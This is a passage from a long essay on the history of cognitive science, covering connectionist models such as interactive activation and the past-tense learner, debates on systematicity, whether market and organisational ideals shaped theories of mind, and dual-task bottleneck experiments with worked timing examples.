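McClelland and colleagues give the example of a display in which W, O and R are clear but a blot means the last letter could be K or R. Suppose that W, O and R each have an activation of 1, that K and R in last position each have 0.5, and that the model has units for just three words. Each letter adds 0.07 times its activation to words that have it in that position and subtracts 0.04 times its activation from words that don't. WORK therefore receives 0.07 × 3.5 − 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.225, from the letters. Each word also subtracts 0.21 times its own activation from the other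 two. With a resting level of 0, a maximum of 1, a minimum of −0.2 and a decay of 0.07, the activations of the word units change as follows.

| Word | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| WORD | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| FORK | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

WORK's lead over WORD more than doubles, and by the third cycle FORK is losing ground. The table leaves out the last step, in which the words send excitation back down to their letters. WORK and FORK both support a final K and nothing supports a final R, so K becomes more active than R and suppresses it. The model produces the word-superiority effect because a letter on its own lacks this extra support from words.

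The model also explains why people are good at identifying letters in invented words they can pronounce, even though it contains no spelling rules. If the display is YEAD and the second letter could be read as E or F, then BEAD, DEAD, HEAD, READ and YEAR all become partly active. None of them dominates, but together they support the E.

The fit is decent evidence that people process the letters of a short word together, but weaker evidence for feedback from words to letters. Dominic Massaro argued in 1989 that a model without feedback, which combines evidence from the letter and its context, fitted such data better. McClelland answered in 1991 with a version that had noise in its input, which made the two kinds of model predict much the same thing, another case of mimicry. The fit is also not evidence for distributed representation, because the feedback model has one unit for each word.

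### Partial cues and damage

McClelland's other model of 1981 stores facts about 27 members of two imaginary gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each person has a unit that exchanges excitation with units for his name, gang, age group, education, marital status and occupation. To find a Shark in his twenties, one activates "Shark" and "20s". Only Ken fits both, so his unit becomes the most active and activates the units for his name and other details. If a detail in the cue is wrong, the model still retrieves the right person, though with a weaker response, unless the cue fits someone else better. Activating "Jets" alone also activates "single", "in his twenties" and "junior high school". Each is true of nine of the fifteen Jets, though no Jet is typical in every respect.

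McClelland and colleagues compared their network with an index, which lists the memories that have each property and fails when the cue contains an error. This is a rather weak comparison, because a serial program that counted how many properties of the cue each person matched would also find Ken and tolerate mistakes. The simulation shows that a network can do this without a special mechanism for handling errors, which counts in favour of the network approach, but it does not show that human memory works this way.

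Their example of a truly distributed memory was a pattern associator, which links one pattern of activity to another. Four units might represent the sight of a rose as +1, −1, −1, +1, and four more its smell as another pattern of +1s and −1s. If the connection between each sight unit and each smell unit is a quarter of the product of their values, the sight pattern reproduces the smell pattern exactly. If one sight unit stops working, every smell unit keeps the right sign at 75 per cent of its strength. If one sight unit has the wrong sign, the strength falls to 50 per cent.

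Performance that declines in proportion to the damage is called graceful degradation. Rumelhart saw it in Alzheimer's disease, where abilities fade gradually, and contrasted it with a serial program, in which one faulty instruction can ruin the whole result. But the contrast has more to do with representation and redundancy than with whether processing is serial or parallel. The Jets and Sharks network works in parallel but would lose Ken altogether if it lost his unit, while a serial computer with backup copies can survive a good deal of damage. A later chapter had more direct evidence for distributed representation. Sejnowski (1987), in *Computation in Cerebral Cortex*, noted that single cortical neurons rarely respond to only one feature and usually respond to a broad range of values.

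### Control without a controller

The case against a central executive was the weakest. Rumelhart called the idea that the brain has none "vaguely derived" from what he knew of the brain. He relied on the Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria, who had found that damage to any one of many regions can impair a complex ability, and that some ability generally remains even after massive damage to the frontal lobes. This is good evidence that no single region is indispensable, but a controller spread over several regions would survive damage too. Rumelhart also accepted that the frontal lobes help people change strategy and hold back impulsive responses, which is much of what a controller would do.

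Two simulations address control more directly. A high-speed film of a skilled typist starting the word "vacuum" showed the right hand moving towards the "u" while the left was typing the "v". Rumelhart and Donald Norman modelled this in 1982 with a unit for each letter that inhibits the units for all later letters. The first letter's unit starts out the most active, and once that letter has been typed, its unit shuts down and the next takes over. The keystrokes come out in order although nothing schedules them. But the model is given the word to type, so it explains how people carry out a plan, not how they choose one.

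In 1984 Geoffrey Hinton simulated a stick figure that reaches for a target without falling over. Each joint had its own processor, and every processor received the hand's distance from the target and the position of the centre of gravity. By Dijkstra's standard, then, the joints were not acting on purely local information. The figure reached the target, but inefficiently, because each processor moved its joint independently of the others. When Hinton added processors that coordinated several joints from above, the number of steps fell sharply.

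### The past tense

Rumelhart and McClelland's most disputed simulation learned the past tense of English verbs. It was a pattern associator that took the sound of a verb's root and produced the sound of its past tense. After training on a few common verbs, it could only reproduce the past tenses it had been shown. After training on more verbs, it began adding "-ed" to verbs it had not been trained on and making errors such as "camed", as children do. McClelland and colleagues concluded that it had in effect acquired the rule, although it contained no rule and no special device for learning language.

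In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Steven Pinker and Alan Prince traced the model's childlike errors to the order of its training. The model was first trained on ten verbs, eight of them irregular. It then received 410 more, so that 80 per cent were regular, and the errors started straight after. Children begin to make such errors without a comparable jump in the proportion of regular verbs they hear. The model also failed on about a third of the new regular verbs it was tested on, and gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail". Because it represented verbs only by their sound, it could not give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses.

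Their criticism refuted the model as an account of how children learn, but it did not show that every network must fail. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a newer type of network that learned nearly all the verbs it was trained on and handled new regular verbs well. A year later Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater found that this network's answers for invented verbs depended heavily on its random starting weights and matched people's answers less closely than an older rule-based model's did. Networks can now do the task, but it is still unclear whether they do it the way people do.

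### Systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main objection was more general and concerned what they called systematicity. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Gureckis explains that a classical system has this property automatically, because the rules that build one thought also build the other. A network trained on the first sentence might not generalise to the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a connectionist network either builds thoughts out of reusable parts, in which case it implements a classical system, or is systematic only by accident of training.

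For thirty years much of the argument was about principle. Then, in 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested networks on simple commands. They trained the networks on "jump" only by itself, and on other verbs in phrases such as "walk twice". A person would immediately understand "jump twice", but at best the networks got about 1 per cent of new combinations with "jump" right.

In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni reported a much better result. They gave 25 people a few examples in an invented language, in which some words stood for coloured circles and others for operations such as repeating a circle three times. People produced the right output for new combinations about 80 per cent of the time. A network of standard design, trained on a long series of small languages whose words changed meaning from one to the next, did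 about as well and made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their network did not automatically generalise in ways it had not practised. Tim Woydt and colleagues argued in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) that such networks succeed only in a narrow version of the training set-up. Also in 2025, Philipp Mondorf and colleagues extended the method to visual puzzles. A small network trained this way was better at combining familiar transformations in new ways than several much larger language models of the time.

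These experiments refute the claim, which many people took from the 1988 paper, that a standard network can't be systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves claimed that nothing in the architecture guarantees systematicity, and that is consistent with a network needing the right training. However, people got about a fifth of the answers wrong, so they may not quite have the perfect systematicity that classical theories explain so easily. None of this is evidence about timing or control, since a classical system can also be parallel.

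### Thought as a series of settled states

PDP's founders accepted a good deal of seriality, which critics often overlooked. McClelland and colleagues wrote that over seconds and minutes thought has "a distinctly sequential character", with two or three changes of state per second. They presented their models as accounts of what happens within each state.

*Schemata and Sequential Thought Processes in PDP Models*, by Rumelhart, Smolensky and colleagues, uses a network of 16 units to show how a network settles on one interpretation of a Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to alternate between facing left and facing right. Each corner of the drawing has two units, one for each view. Neighbouring units that belong to the same view excite each other, and units that conflict inhibit each other. The network has 65,536 possible on-off patterns, but with weak input it nearly always settles into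 one of the two in which all the corners agree. John Hopfield had shown in 1982 that networks of this type settle because, when connections are symmetrical and units update one at a time, every change moves the network towards a state that satisfies more of its constraints, even though each unit responds only to its own input.

Rumelhart and colleagues supposed that a network takes a few tenths of a second to settle and that the settled state lasts about half a second. On these assumptions, a mental process shorter than about half a second is essentially parallel, and one that takes several seconds is a series of states. Distributed representation is the reason for the series, because if a thought is a pattern over a whole set of units, that set can hold only one thought at a time.

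Rumelhart and colleagues built a 67-unit network that settles on a move in noughts and crosses. A second, nearly identical network settled on the opponent's reply, and the pair could simulate a game by passing moves back and forth. For harder problems, the researchers said that "parallel processing alone will not do the trick". Most people can't see the answer to 343 × 822, but they can see that 3 times 2 is 6, write it down, and look at the page again for the next step. With practice they can imagine the page instead. The researchers called their account "highly speculative", and noughts and crosses is not a demanding test. But the account is close to Newell and Simon's in treating deliberate thought as a sequence of steps. The two camps still disagreed about what happens within each step, and about whether anything like a central processor chooses the next one.

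### Why the change came when it did

The founders seem to have been motivated first by problems in explaining behaviour. Rumelhart wrote that much of the motivation came from schema theory's failure to explain how people understand even very simple stories. Schema theory describes knowledge as structured outlines of familiar situations. The interactive activation model dates from 1981, and its designers set its connections by hand, so a new learning algorithm cannot have led them to it.

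Learning algorithms better explain why so many others followed after 1986. Minsky and Papert had shown that single-layer networks, such as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, were impractical for computing certain functions, including parity (whether the number of active points is odd or even). Networks with hidden units, which lie between input and output, could compute parity, but nobody had a good general method for training them. The 1986 volumes offered several. The most influential, back-propagation, passes the error in the output backwards through the network to work out how each connection should change. Smolensky pointed out in *Proper treatment of connectionism* that no one has to specify what the hidden units should compute.

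Such a method lets researchers model almost any task for which they have examples. That usefulness is a good reason to adopt it, but it is little evidence that minds work that way. Back-propagation is a particularly poor guide to the brain because it sends error signals backwards along connections in a way that, according to Gureckis, matches no real neural circuit.

Parallel hardware probably mattered much less. A serial computer could run these simulations, and the units in the noughts-and-crosses network updated one at a time. Rumelhart thought the parallel machines of the day were a misleading guide, because their processors had tens of neighbours at most, while neurons have thousands. He saw more influence from serial technology, and complained that the step-by-step programming languages of the time had shaped theories of cognition too strongly.

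## Whether organisational ideals shaped models of mind

Rumelhart and his colleagues said that problems in psychology and facts about the brain led them to parallel models. Other writers suspect that wider ideals about society also helped lead to these models. Mitchel Resnick, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studied how people learn with computers, observed in *Beyond the Centralized Mindset* (1996) that people were increasingly choosing decentralised models for their organisations, technologies and theories.

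Resnick did not claim that one of these trends caused another. A bolder claim is that a taste for decentralised firms and markets led researchers to decentralised theories of mind, more or less regardless of the experiments. The dates of the usual examples give that claim little support. Slides about Resnick's work, hosted on the website Serendip Studio, include the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 and a 1989 article against corporate pyramids, along with Adam Smith and Charles Darwin. The modern examples are too late to have caused the interactive activation model of 1981, and Smith and Darwin are too early to explain why connectionism caught on when it did. A common mood might still have influenced all of these developments, but someone would have to show that it reached the researchers.

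### Papert's cultural explanation

Papert argued for a cultural explanation of connectionism's revival in *One AI or Many?* (1988, reprinted on The Daily Papert). He retold the field's history as the story of Snow White, with neural networks as the princess and Minsky and himself as the huntsmen sent to kill her. The technical explanation was that powerful parallel computers and new learning algorithms had revived the field. Papert didn't believe this, because the influential demonstrations ran on small computers and could easily have been done in 1970. One network in the 1986 *Parallel Distributed Processing* volumes took 2,232 training cycles to learn to tell whether two binary inputs were different.

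He thought supercomputers had mattered as an image in people's minds, not as machines. He said much the same of biology. Its prestige was rising, but the models did not depend on its technical findings. He also saw a general turn away from "hard-edged rationalism" towards more holistic ways of thinking.

Papert's argument works against the hardware explanation but not against the one based on learning algorithms, which few people knew in 1970. He could have made a better case by citing Paul Werbos, who described back-propagation in his 1974 doctoral thesis and attracted little interest. People neglected a usable method for a decade, which suggests that something besides the method mattered in 1986. But an obscure thesis is also easier to overlook than two volumes full of working examples.

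Papert gave no direct evidence for his cultural causes, such as letters or interviews, and he was hardly neutral, since connectionists were blaming his book for their lost decade. His causes also have little to do with firms or markets. But he did draw one analogy from organisations, writing that people keep activities in separate rooms and offices because they know how untidy it gets when everything happens everywhere at once. Anyone who modelled the mind on an office would therefore have been suspicious of distributed representation. Papert and Minsky also had a mathematical reason for this suspicion, having proved that for some perceptrons, learning two tasks in the same network can be arbitrarily many times harder than learning each separately.

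### What Hayek wrote, and when

The most specific version of the claim concerns the economist Friedrich Hayek. In a 1945 essay, he argued that no single mind can hold all the knowledge an economy depends on, because that knowledge exists only in scattered and often contradictory pieces held by separate people. A market coordinates those people without anyone seeing the whole. In 1952 he published a book that presented a theory of the mind as a network of nerve connections. Pasquinelli (2021), in *How to Make a Class*, calls that book the first systematic treatise on connectionism and argues that Hayek used it to support an ideological view of the market. Halpern (2025), in *Models, Markets, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that economists and computer scientists came to treat minds, machines and markets as the same kind of networked intelligence.

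In *The Sensory Order*, Hayek (1952) sought to explain why people perceive the world in a different order from the one physics describes. He proposed that the nervous system classifies stimuli, much as a machine might sort balls of many sizes into a few receptacles. The balls in one receptacle form a class only because the machine treats them alike. In his theory, a nerve impulse gets its meaning only from its place in the whole system of connections and from the other impulses that accompany it. He thought one could in principle build the same order from electrical or chemical parts.

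Hayek said in the preface to *The Sensory Order* that the whole principle of the theory was in a paper he had written as a student more than thirty years before. A later edition, *The Sensory Order and Other Writings on the Foundations of Theoretical Psychology*, prints that paper and dates it to 1920, 25 years before his essay on knowledge. Hayek later said he was a mild socialist at the time and that Ludwig von Mises's 1922 book on socialism changed his mind, so the theory can't have begun as a defence of markets. Pasquinelli reconstructs Hayek's argument from the economics back to the theory of cognition. That may be a fair account of how the ideas support one another, but Hayek came up with the theory of cognition first.

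Economics may still have influenced the 1952 book. Hayek wrote that his psychological idea had often helped him with the methods of the social sciences, and that a concern with social theory had eventually forced him back to psychology. In a passage that Pasquinelli uses as an epigraph, Hayek says he liked to compare the flow of nerve impulses to "a stock of capital being nourished by inputs". This is good evidence that his habits as an economist affected how he pictured the brain, but comparing nerve impulses to capital has nothing to do with whether anyone is in charge. He also had newer scientific sources. Lewis (2016), in *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice*, examined drafts of the book and traced the influence of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in animals and machines.

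Halpern gets an important link wrong when she says that Hayek inherited his idea of intelligence spread across a network directly from the psychologist Donald Hebb. Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior* came out in 1949, too late to have influenced Hayek's essay of 1945, let alone his student paper of 1920. Hayek wrote in the preface to his own book that Hebb's appeared when the final version of his was practically finished, and that it was similar enough that he wondered for a while whether to publish.

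It is also debatable whether Hayek was a connectionist. Like later connectionists, he thought that experience forms the connections and meaning depends on the pattern of activity. But he offered only what he called an "explanation of the principle", and thought people might never understand the details. Connectionists specify how much each connection changes, then run the network to see how it behaves. The nervous system Hayek described was also hierarchical, with higher centres that receive signals from lower ones. Such a hierarchy need not have a controller at the top, but one would not expect it from someone copying a market.

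### What Rosenblatt took from Hayek

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron is the best place to look for Hayek's influence on actual neural networks, because Rosenblatt acknowledged it. In *The Perceptron* (1958), he called the work of Hebb and Hayek the "most suggestive" for his theory, but complained that theorists of their type had been so inexact that it was hard to tell whether the systems they described could work.

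He then set out five assumptions that he had taken from Hebb, Hayek and two others, Albert Uttley and Ross Ashby:

- The important connections are largely random at birth and differ from one organism to another.
- Activity changes the cells, so that a stimulus becomes more or less likely to set off a given response.
- Similar stimuli come to activate the same responding cells, and dissimilar ones come to activate different cells.
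- Reward and punishment can help or hinder the formation of connections.
- Which stimuli count as similar depends on the organism and its surroundings, not on any fixed geometrical property.

The last of these is close to Hayek's theory of classification. None of them is about markets, and Rosenblatt's references include *The Sensory Order* but no economics. Hebb seems to have mattered more to him than Hayek did. In his conclusion, Rosenblatt compared his theory with Hebb's in some detail and said that Hebb's work had helped inspire much of his own.

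Halpern's earlier article, *The Future will not be Calculated* (2022), says that Hayek, Hebb and Rosenblatt all thought minds, machines and economies could adapt without government. None of Rosenblatt's assumptions supports the part about economies. Rosenblatt (1962) described a perceptron as primarily a model of the brain.

In one of Rosenblatt's designs, which he called the gamma system, active cells gain strength at the expense of inactive cells that feed the same response, and the total stays constant. If two cells each have a strength of 5 and only one is active, they might move to 6 and 4. Rosenblatt's reason was that cells might compete for metabolic materials. The design's resemblance to two firms competing for the same customers could easily mislead readers about its origin.

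The economist influenced the perceptron through his psychological theory. According to New Left Review's *Unlearning Machines*, Pasquinelli's later book traces connectionism mainly through the neuroscience and self-organisation theories of Warren McCulloch, Walter Pitts and Ashby. This is a more convincing account of its origins.

Influence in the other direction, from models of the brain to organisations, is easier to find. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), the management consultant Stafford Beer based the design of companies on the human nervous system, and Salvador Allende's socialist government in Chile hired him to help run its nationalised industries. His work for Allende is evidence against the assumption that a network model of the mind goes with free-market politics.

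### Firms, factories and the serial model

If organisational ideals are a reason to distrust connectionism, symbolic AI should be checked for them too. Herbert Simon is the obvious case, because he studied administration before he studied thinking. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he described people who have too little knowledge and attention to make fully rational decisions. He argued that organisations help by dividing a decision into parts and passing instructions and information through a hierarchy. Nine years later, he and his colleagues had developed the Logic Theorist, an early symbolic AI program.

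Organisation theory probably influenced Herbert Simon's psychology, since the limited problem-solver of *Human Problem Solving* is recognisably the limited decision-maker of *Administrative Behavior*. But it can't easily explain why he thought people process information serially. A firm's departments all work at once under common direction, so a model of the mind based on a firm would have been parallel, with central control. The idea of serial processing is much more likely to have come from the computer.

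The computer has its own organisational history, though. In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony used Adam Smith's account of the division of labour to produce enormous mathematical tables. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, a second group turned them into simple instructions, and dozens of people who needed only to add and subtract did the calculations. Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, studied this scheme closely. Simon and Newell recounted this history in 1958 and joked that the computer's real inventor was Smith. Simon had himself divided a program's work among people. In January 1956, before the Logic Theorist ran on a machine, he gave his wife, his children and some graduate students a card each and had them act out its subroutines.

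These facts show that the designers of calculating machines learnt from the organisation of work, but not that Simon modelled the mind as serial because he liked hierarchical firms. Simon's family acted out the program after he and his colleagues had designed it, and a program for a machine that executes one instruction at a time would be serial whatever its designers thought of management.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has a more convincing explanation. In 1991 he proposed that scientists turn their tools into theories. Once they are used to an instrument, they begin to think that what they study works like it. His first example was statistics. After statistical tests became routine in psychology, psychologists began to describe the mind as a statistician. In Harold Kelley's 1967 theory, for instance, people explain one another's behaviour by something like an analysis of variance, a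 standard method for separating the effects of several factors. In 1996 Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein applied the idea to computers. They argued that it explains both why Newell and Simon thought of the mind as a computer program and why many psychologists accepted this only after they began using computers themselves.

Serial computers came before serial theories of thought, which fits Gigerenzer's thesis. The thesis explains connectionism less well, because connectionists ran their simulations on ordinary serial computers and still arrived at parallel theories. One could reply that their real tool was the method of fitting a model to examples by reducing its errors, and that they came to think the brain learns in a similar way. That is plausible for those who took up connectionism after 1986, but not for the designers of the interactive activation model, which involved no learning.

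Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986), the most openly organisational theory of the period, describes the mind as a large number of simple agents, none of them intelligent alone. Resnick cites the book to support his view that the mind consists of thousands of interacting entities and that the single self is a useful illusion. But many of Minsky's agents supervise others. To make a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder calls on Begin, Add and End, and Add in turn calls on Find, Get and Put. Minsky also credited Papert with the principle that mental growth depends on new administrative ways of using what one already knows. His theory therefore has many agents and many small centres of control, which shows that a researcher could explicitly model the mind on a society without leaving out managers.

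### The bias towards a centre

Resnick thought that most people were biased towards central control. To study this bias, he wrote StarLogo, a programming language in which thousands of simulated creatures follow simple rules at the same time, and worked with about a dozen high-school students for eight to ten sessions each.

Two students, Ari and Fadhil, simulated cars on a one-lane road. Each car slowed down if another was close ahead and otherwise sped up to the limit. Students who had not seen the program run expected the cars to spread out evenly, since nothing was blocking the road, but traffic jams formed. The cars had started at random distances from one another, so some were too close to the car ahead and braked, which made the cars behind them brake too. When Ari and Fadhil started the cars at equal distances, no jams formed.

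Another student, Callie, worked with Resnick on termites that gather wood chips. Each termite picked up a chip when it bumped into one, and put it down when it bumped into another. Nothing stopped the termites from raiding existing piles, and both Callie and Resnick doubted that the rule would work. With 1,000 termites and 2,000 chips, there were about 100 piles after 2,000 steps and only 34 after 20,000. Termites drop chips only where there are already some, so a pile that disappears can't start again, and the number of piles can only fall. Two boys who wanted simulated ants to collect their dead resisted a similar rule for a long time. One of them suggested that a leader might tell the ants where to go.

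Some of Resnick's other evidence links this bias directly to social institutions. Children who used an earlier programming language he designed, which had several communicating agents, always put one agent in charge. One child called it "the teacher" and another "the mother". He also cites David Leiser's interviews with Israeli children aged 8 to 15, nearly half of whom thought the government set all prices and paid all salaries.

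Resnick's study had a small and unusual sample, a dozen students who had agreed to come to MIT, and no comparison group. Resnick also suggested projects to the students and challenged their assumptions, so he was not a neutral observer. The study is decent evidence that people's first guess is often a leader or an outside cause, but it provides little evidence about how strong the tendency is in trained scientists.

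It also contains a small example of the opposite bias. When Resnick suggested telling the termites where to take their chips, Callie called the idea boring, "cause you're telling them what to do". She agreed, when he asked, that the decentralised version was also more realistic. But she first objected because she preferred piles the termites had made by themselves, not because of how real termites behave.

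Resnick's evidence about scientists comes from the history of research on slime moulds, which are single cells that gather into clusters at one stage of their lives. Biologists believed that special "founder" or "pacemaker" cells sent out a chemical signal and the rest came to them. In 1970 Evelyn Fox Keller and Lee Segel published a mathematical model in which identical cells gather without such leaders. Researchers went on assuming pacemakers and began to accept the alternative only in the early 1980s, after further work by Cohen and Hagan. Keller wrote in 1985 that her colleagues' enthusiasm for pacemakers suggested they regarded the question as closed.

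The story comes from Keller, whose own model was being neglected, and a model that shows cells could gather without pacemakers doesn't show that they do. Biologists also had a reason to believe in pacemakers, because they could see waves of movement spreading from particular points. Later experiments partly supported both sides. In 2010 Thomas Gregor and colleagues filmed the chemical signal in living cells and found that the pulses came from a fixed place, although cells constantly moved in and out of it. Changing how much of the chemical surrounded single cells could also switch them between silence and rhythmic pulsing. Biologists were therefore right that the waves had centres, but wrong to assume that these needed permanent leader cells.

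### When a coordinator helps

Resnick observed that people see leaders where there are none, and they may see a central executive in the brain for the same reason. The philosopher Andy Clark cited Resnick in support of a decentralised view of cognition. Dix (2007), in *Single-track minds*, agreed with much of Clark's position but objected that this bias is itself a feature of human thinking that needs explaining. Humans have survived with the habit of looking for centres, so it is probably useful.

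Dix compared two kinds of traffic that work without a coordinator. At a crowded crossroads in Rome, late at night with the traffic lights off, every driver edged into whatever gap opened, and the jam cleared quite quickly. On single-track roads in the Scottish Highlands, whoever reaches a passing place first usually waits there. This custom fails when the road gets too full. If four cars meet four others at a passing place with room for one, the first car can pull in, but the car opposite then drives past it and comes face to face with the second. A whole line of cars has to reverse, and no driver can tell from his seat how far they need to go, so people get out and start to organise.

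Resnick gives an example of the same type, though for another purpose. The Port Authority in New York increased traffic through the Holland Tunnel by 6 per cent by holding some cars back at the entrance.

Dix's point about survival is fairly weak, since a habit can persist because it does little harm, and he allows that this one might be an accident of how the brain is built. The roads are a better argument because they show that some problems can be solved only slowly, or not at all, from local information alone. A mind that has to solve such problems would benefit from some coordination, as Hinton's simulated reaching figure did. This is a reason to expect coordination in the brain, but it doesn't show whether one component provides it.

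Resnick might agree. He admitted that he had sometimes oversimplified the contrast between centralised and decentralised systems because he thought people undervalued decentralised ones, and he called for ways to combine the two. Dix describes one such combination at Benetton, which used a computer to fit clothing patterns onto cloth with little waste. The computer moved the pieces in small steps, while an experienced cutter watched and moved large pieces to new places.

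### How to tell influence from resemblance

None of these histories can refute a theory. Even if Newell and Simon believed that thought is serial because they had a serial computer, thought may still be serial. The origin of an idea can explain why people accepted it on weak evidence, but that explanation requires evidence that the supposed source influenced them.

A source can only have shaped a theory if it came first, and the dates rule out Hebb as the source of Hayek's theory. There must also be a documented route between the two, such as a citation, a draft or a letter. The hardest part is to find something in the theory that came from the source and that the evidence of the time didn't require. The computer's influence on Newell and Simon meets all three conditions, the last because neither puzzles nor limits on memory required a system that does one thing at a time. The dates and a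 citation support Hayek's influence on Rosenblatt, but most of the ideas Rosenblatt took from him were also in Hebb, so it is hard to say what Hayek added.

The only evidence so far that ideals about firms and markets produced the connectionism of the 1980s is the resemblance between them. Stronger evidence would include notebooks or letters in which connectionism's founders appealed to such ideals when choosing between models. It would also include a finding that, among research groups with the same computers and data, those where decentralised management was in favour took up connectionism sooner.

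If organisational ideals shaped models of mind, they most likely shaped the weakest claims on both sides. Simon's claim that thought is basically serial and Rumelhart's claim that the brain has no central executive were both about how the whole mind is organised. No experiment of the time could test that directly, so their assumptions about how a well-run system works had more room to affect their conclusions. Measurements supported the claim that people process the letters of a short word together, so it needs no cultural explanation.

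## Dual-task experiments and the central bottleneck, 1952–2025

Newell and Simon claimed that the whole system does one thing at a time, and the most direct way to test this is to give people two things to do. In 1931 Telford found that people react more slowly when one signal follows soon after another. The delay became known as the psychological refractory period, after the short interval in which a nerve cell that has just fired can't fire again. According to *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance*, pressing a button in response to one signal can delay the next response by half a second or more, in which time a car at 30 miles an hour would travel about seven metres further before the driver braked.

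In 1952 the psychologist Alan Welford proposed that the delay occurs because the decision about the second signal has to wait until the decision about the first is finished. This became known as the single-channel hypothesis. From 1984 Harold Pashler narrowed the limit to one stage, the selection of a response, which he regarded as a central bottleneck that can serve only one task at a time. The evidence for a serial stage was therefore improving as connectionism became popular, and by the late 1980s recent results went against the view that the mind is parallel throughout.

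### A timeline for two tasks

In a typical experiment, a person hears a tone and presses one of two keys according to its pitch, and soon afterwards sees a letter and presses one of two other keys. Each task has three stages: perceiving the stimulus, selecting the response and making the movement. In Pashler's model, perception and movement can overlap with any stage of the other task, but a person can select only one response at a time.

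Suppose that in each task perception takes 100 ms, selection 150 ms and movement 100 ms, so that either task alone takes 350 ms. The first task occupies the selection stage from 100 to 250 ms. If the second stimulus appears 50 ms after the first, the person has perceived it by 150 ms but can't start selecting a response until 250 ms. Selection then ends at 400 ms and the movement at 500 ms, which is 450 ms after the second stimulus appeared.

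| Gap between stimuli | Second stimulus perceived at | Second selection starts at | Second response at | Second reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 500 |
| 50 | 150 | 250 | 500 | 450 |
| 100 | 200 | 250 | 500 | 400 |
| 150 | 250 | 250 | 500 | 350 |
| 300 | 400 | 400 | 650 | 350 |

At gaps of up to 150 ms, the second response comes 500 ms after the first stimulus, so shortening the gap by one millisecond adds one millisecond to the second reaction time. Plotted against the gap, the second reaction time falls with a slope of −1 and then levels off. *Refractoriness in Sustained Visuo-Manual Control* gives this one-for-one increase as the prediction of the single-channel hypothesis.

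The slope helps distinguish a bottleneck from other explanations. If the two tasks didn't interfere, the slope would be zero. If doing both merely distracted people, reaction times would rise at short gaps, but there would be no reason to expect a rise of one millisecond for each millisecond cut from the gap. If people could do part of the second selection during the wait without slowing the first, the slope would be shallower than −1. In practice, the curve of average reaction times bends gradually because the stages take longer on some trials than on others, so only the shortest gaps give a fair test.

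Pashler also had a second test, which slows one stage at a time, much as systems factorial technology does. Under the bottleneck model, if the second stimulus is so faint that perceiving it takes 50 ms longer, the second response comes 50 ms later at a gap of 300 ms. At a gap of zero it comes no later, because the person would have spent those 50 ms waiting anyway. If choosing the second response takes 50 ms longer instead, the response comes 50 ms later at every gap, because selection comes after the wait. In 1989 Pashler and James Johnston reported that the effect of a fainter stimulus shrank at short gaps. This result is harder to explain away than the slope, because it shows that people can go on perceiving the second stimulus while a later stage is delayed.

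Researchers have since run hundreds of studies of this type. *Pseudo‐mechanistic Explanations in Psychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that they mostly confirmed what Telford suspected in 1931, and that nobody tried to explain why selecting a response should be easier to overload than the other stages. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't challenge the finding that the limit is in response selection.

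### Sharing and scheduling

Two rival accounts accept the delay but deny that response selection is strictly serial. David Navon and Jeff Miller in 2002, and Michael Tombu and Pierre Jolicoeur in 2003, argued that people can select two responses at once, with both selections sharing a limited capacity. *Advancing an account of hierarchical dual-task control* explains that the serial and capacity-sharing accounts both place the limit at response selection, but differ on whether the capacity must go to one task at a time or can be split between tasks in varying proportions.

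Suppose that the two selections in the example split the capacity equally whenever both are under way, each running at half speed. At a gap of 50 ms, the first task uses the full capacity from 100 to 150 ms. Its remaining 100 ms of work then takes 200 ms, so it finishes selecting at 350 ms and its response comes at 450 ms. By 350 ms, the second task has done 100 ms of its work. It completes the last 50 ms at full speed, finishes selecting at 400 ms and responds at 500 ms, the same time as in the bottleneck model.

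| Gap | First reaction time, bottleneck | First reaction time, equal sharing | Second reaction time, either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 350 | 500 | 500 |
| 50 | 350 | 450 | 450 |
| 100 | 350 | 400 | 400 |
| 150 | 350 | 350 | 350 |

This is the same mimicry that undermined Sternberg's straight line. The slope of −1 is good evidence that the two tasks compete for a limited central stage, but it doesn't show that the stage is serial. We need the first reaction time to test that, and according to *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking*, the gap usually has little effect on it. This favours the bottleneck, though less than it appears to, because experimenters often tell people to answer the first stimulus first. Someone who can share capacity but follows this instruction by giving all of it to the first task will produce the same reaction times as someone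 with a bottleneck.

*Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck* describes a better test that combined a judgement about a number with a judgement about a tone. First responses slowed at short gaps, as sharing predicts. But sharing also predicts that a harder first task should delay the first response more when the gap is short. In the example, 50 ms of extra selection work would delay the first response by 50 ms at a long gap and by 100 ms at a gap of 50 ms. In the experiment, making the number judgement harder did not delay first responses more at short gaps than at long ones.

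Other results suggest that the bottleneck is not a fixed part of the brain's structure. *Parallel and serial task processing in the PRP paradigm* describes experiments by Carola Lehle and Ronald Hübner in which people told to work in parallel showed more interference between tasks than people told to work serially. Without instructions, people tended towards parallel processing. A follow-up study that recorded heart rate and skin conductance found that working serially took more effort. If the bottleneck were fixed, instructions should not be able to remove it, and working serially should not take more effort.

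Bernhard Hommel found a more specific sign of overlap. Suppose the first task calls for pressing a left-hand key and the second for saying "left" or "right". People press the key faster when the correct word is "left", even though, under the bottleneck account, they should not have selected the word yet. *Two sources of task prioritization* takes this as evidence that at least the activation of responses runs in parallel. The bottleneck account could still hold if activating a response differs from finally choosing it. That distinction is plausible, but it leaves much less of the process in the serial stage.

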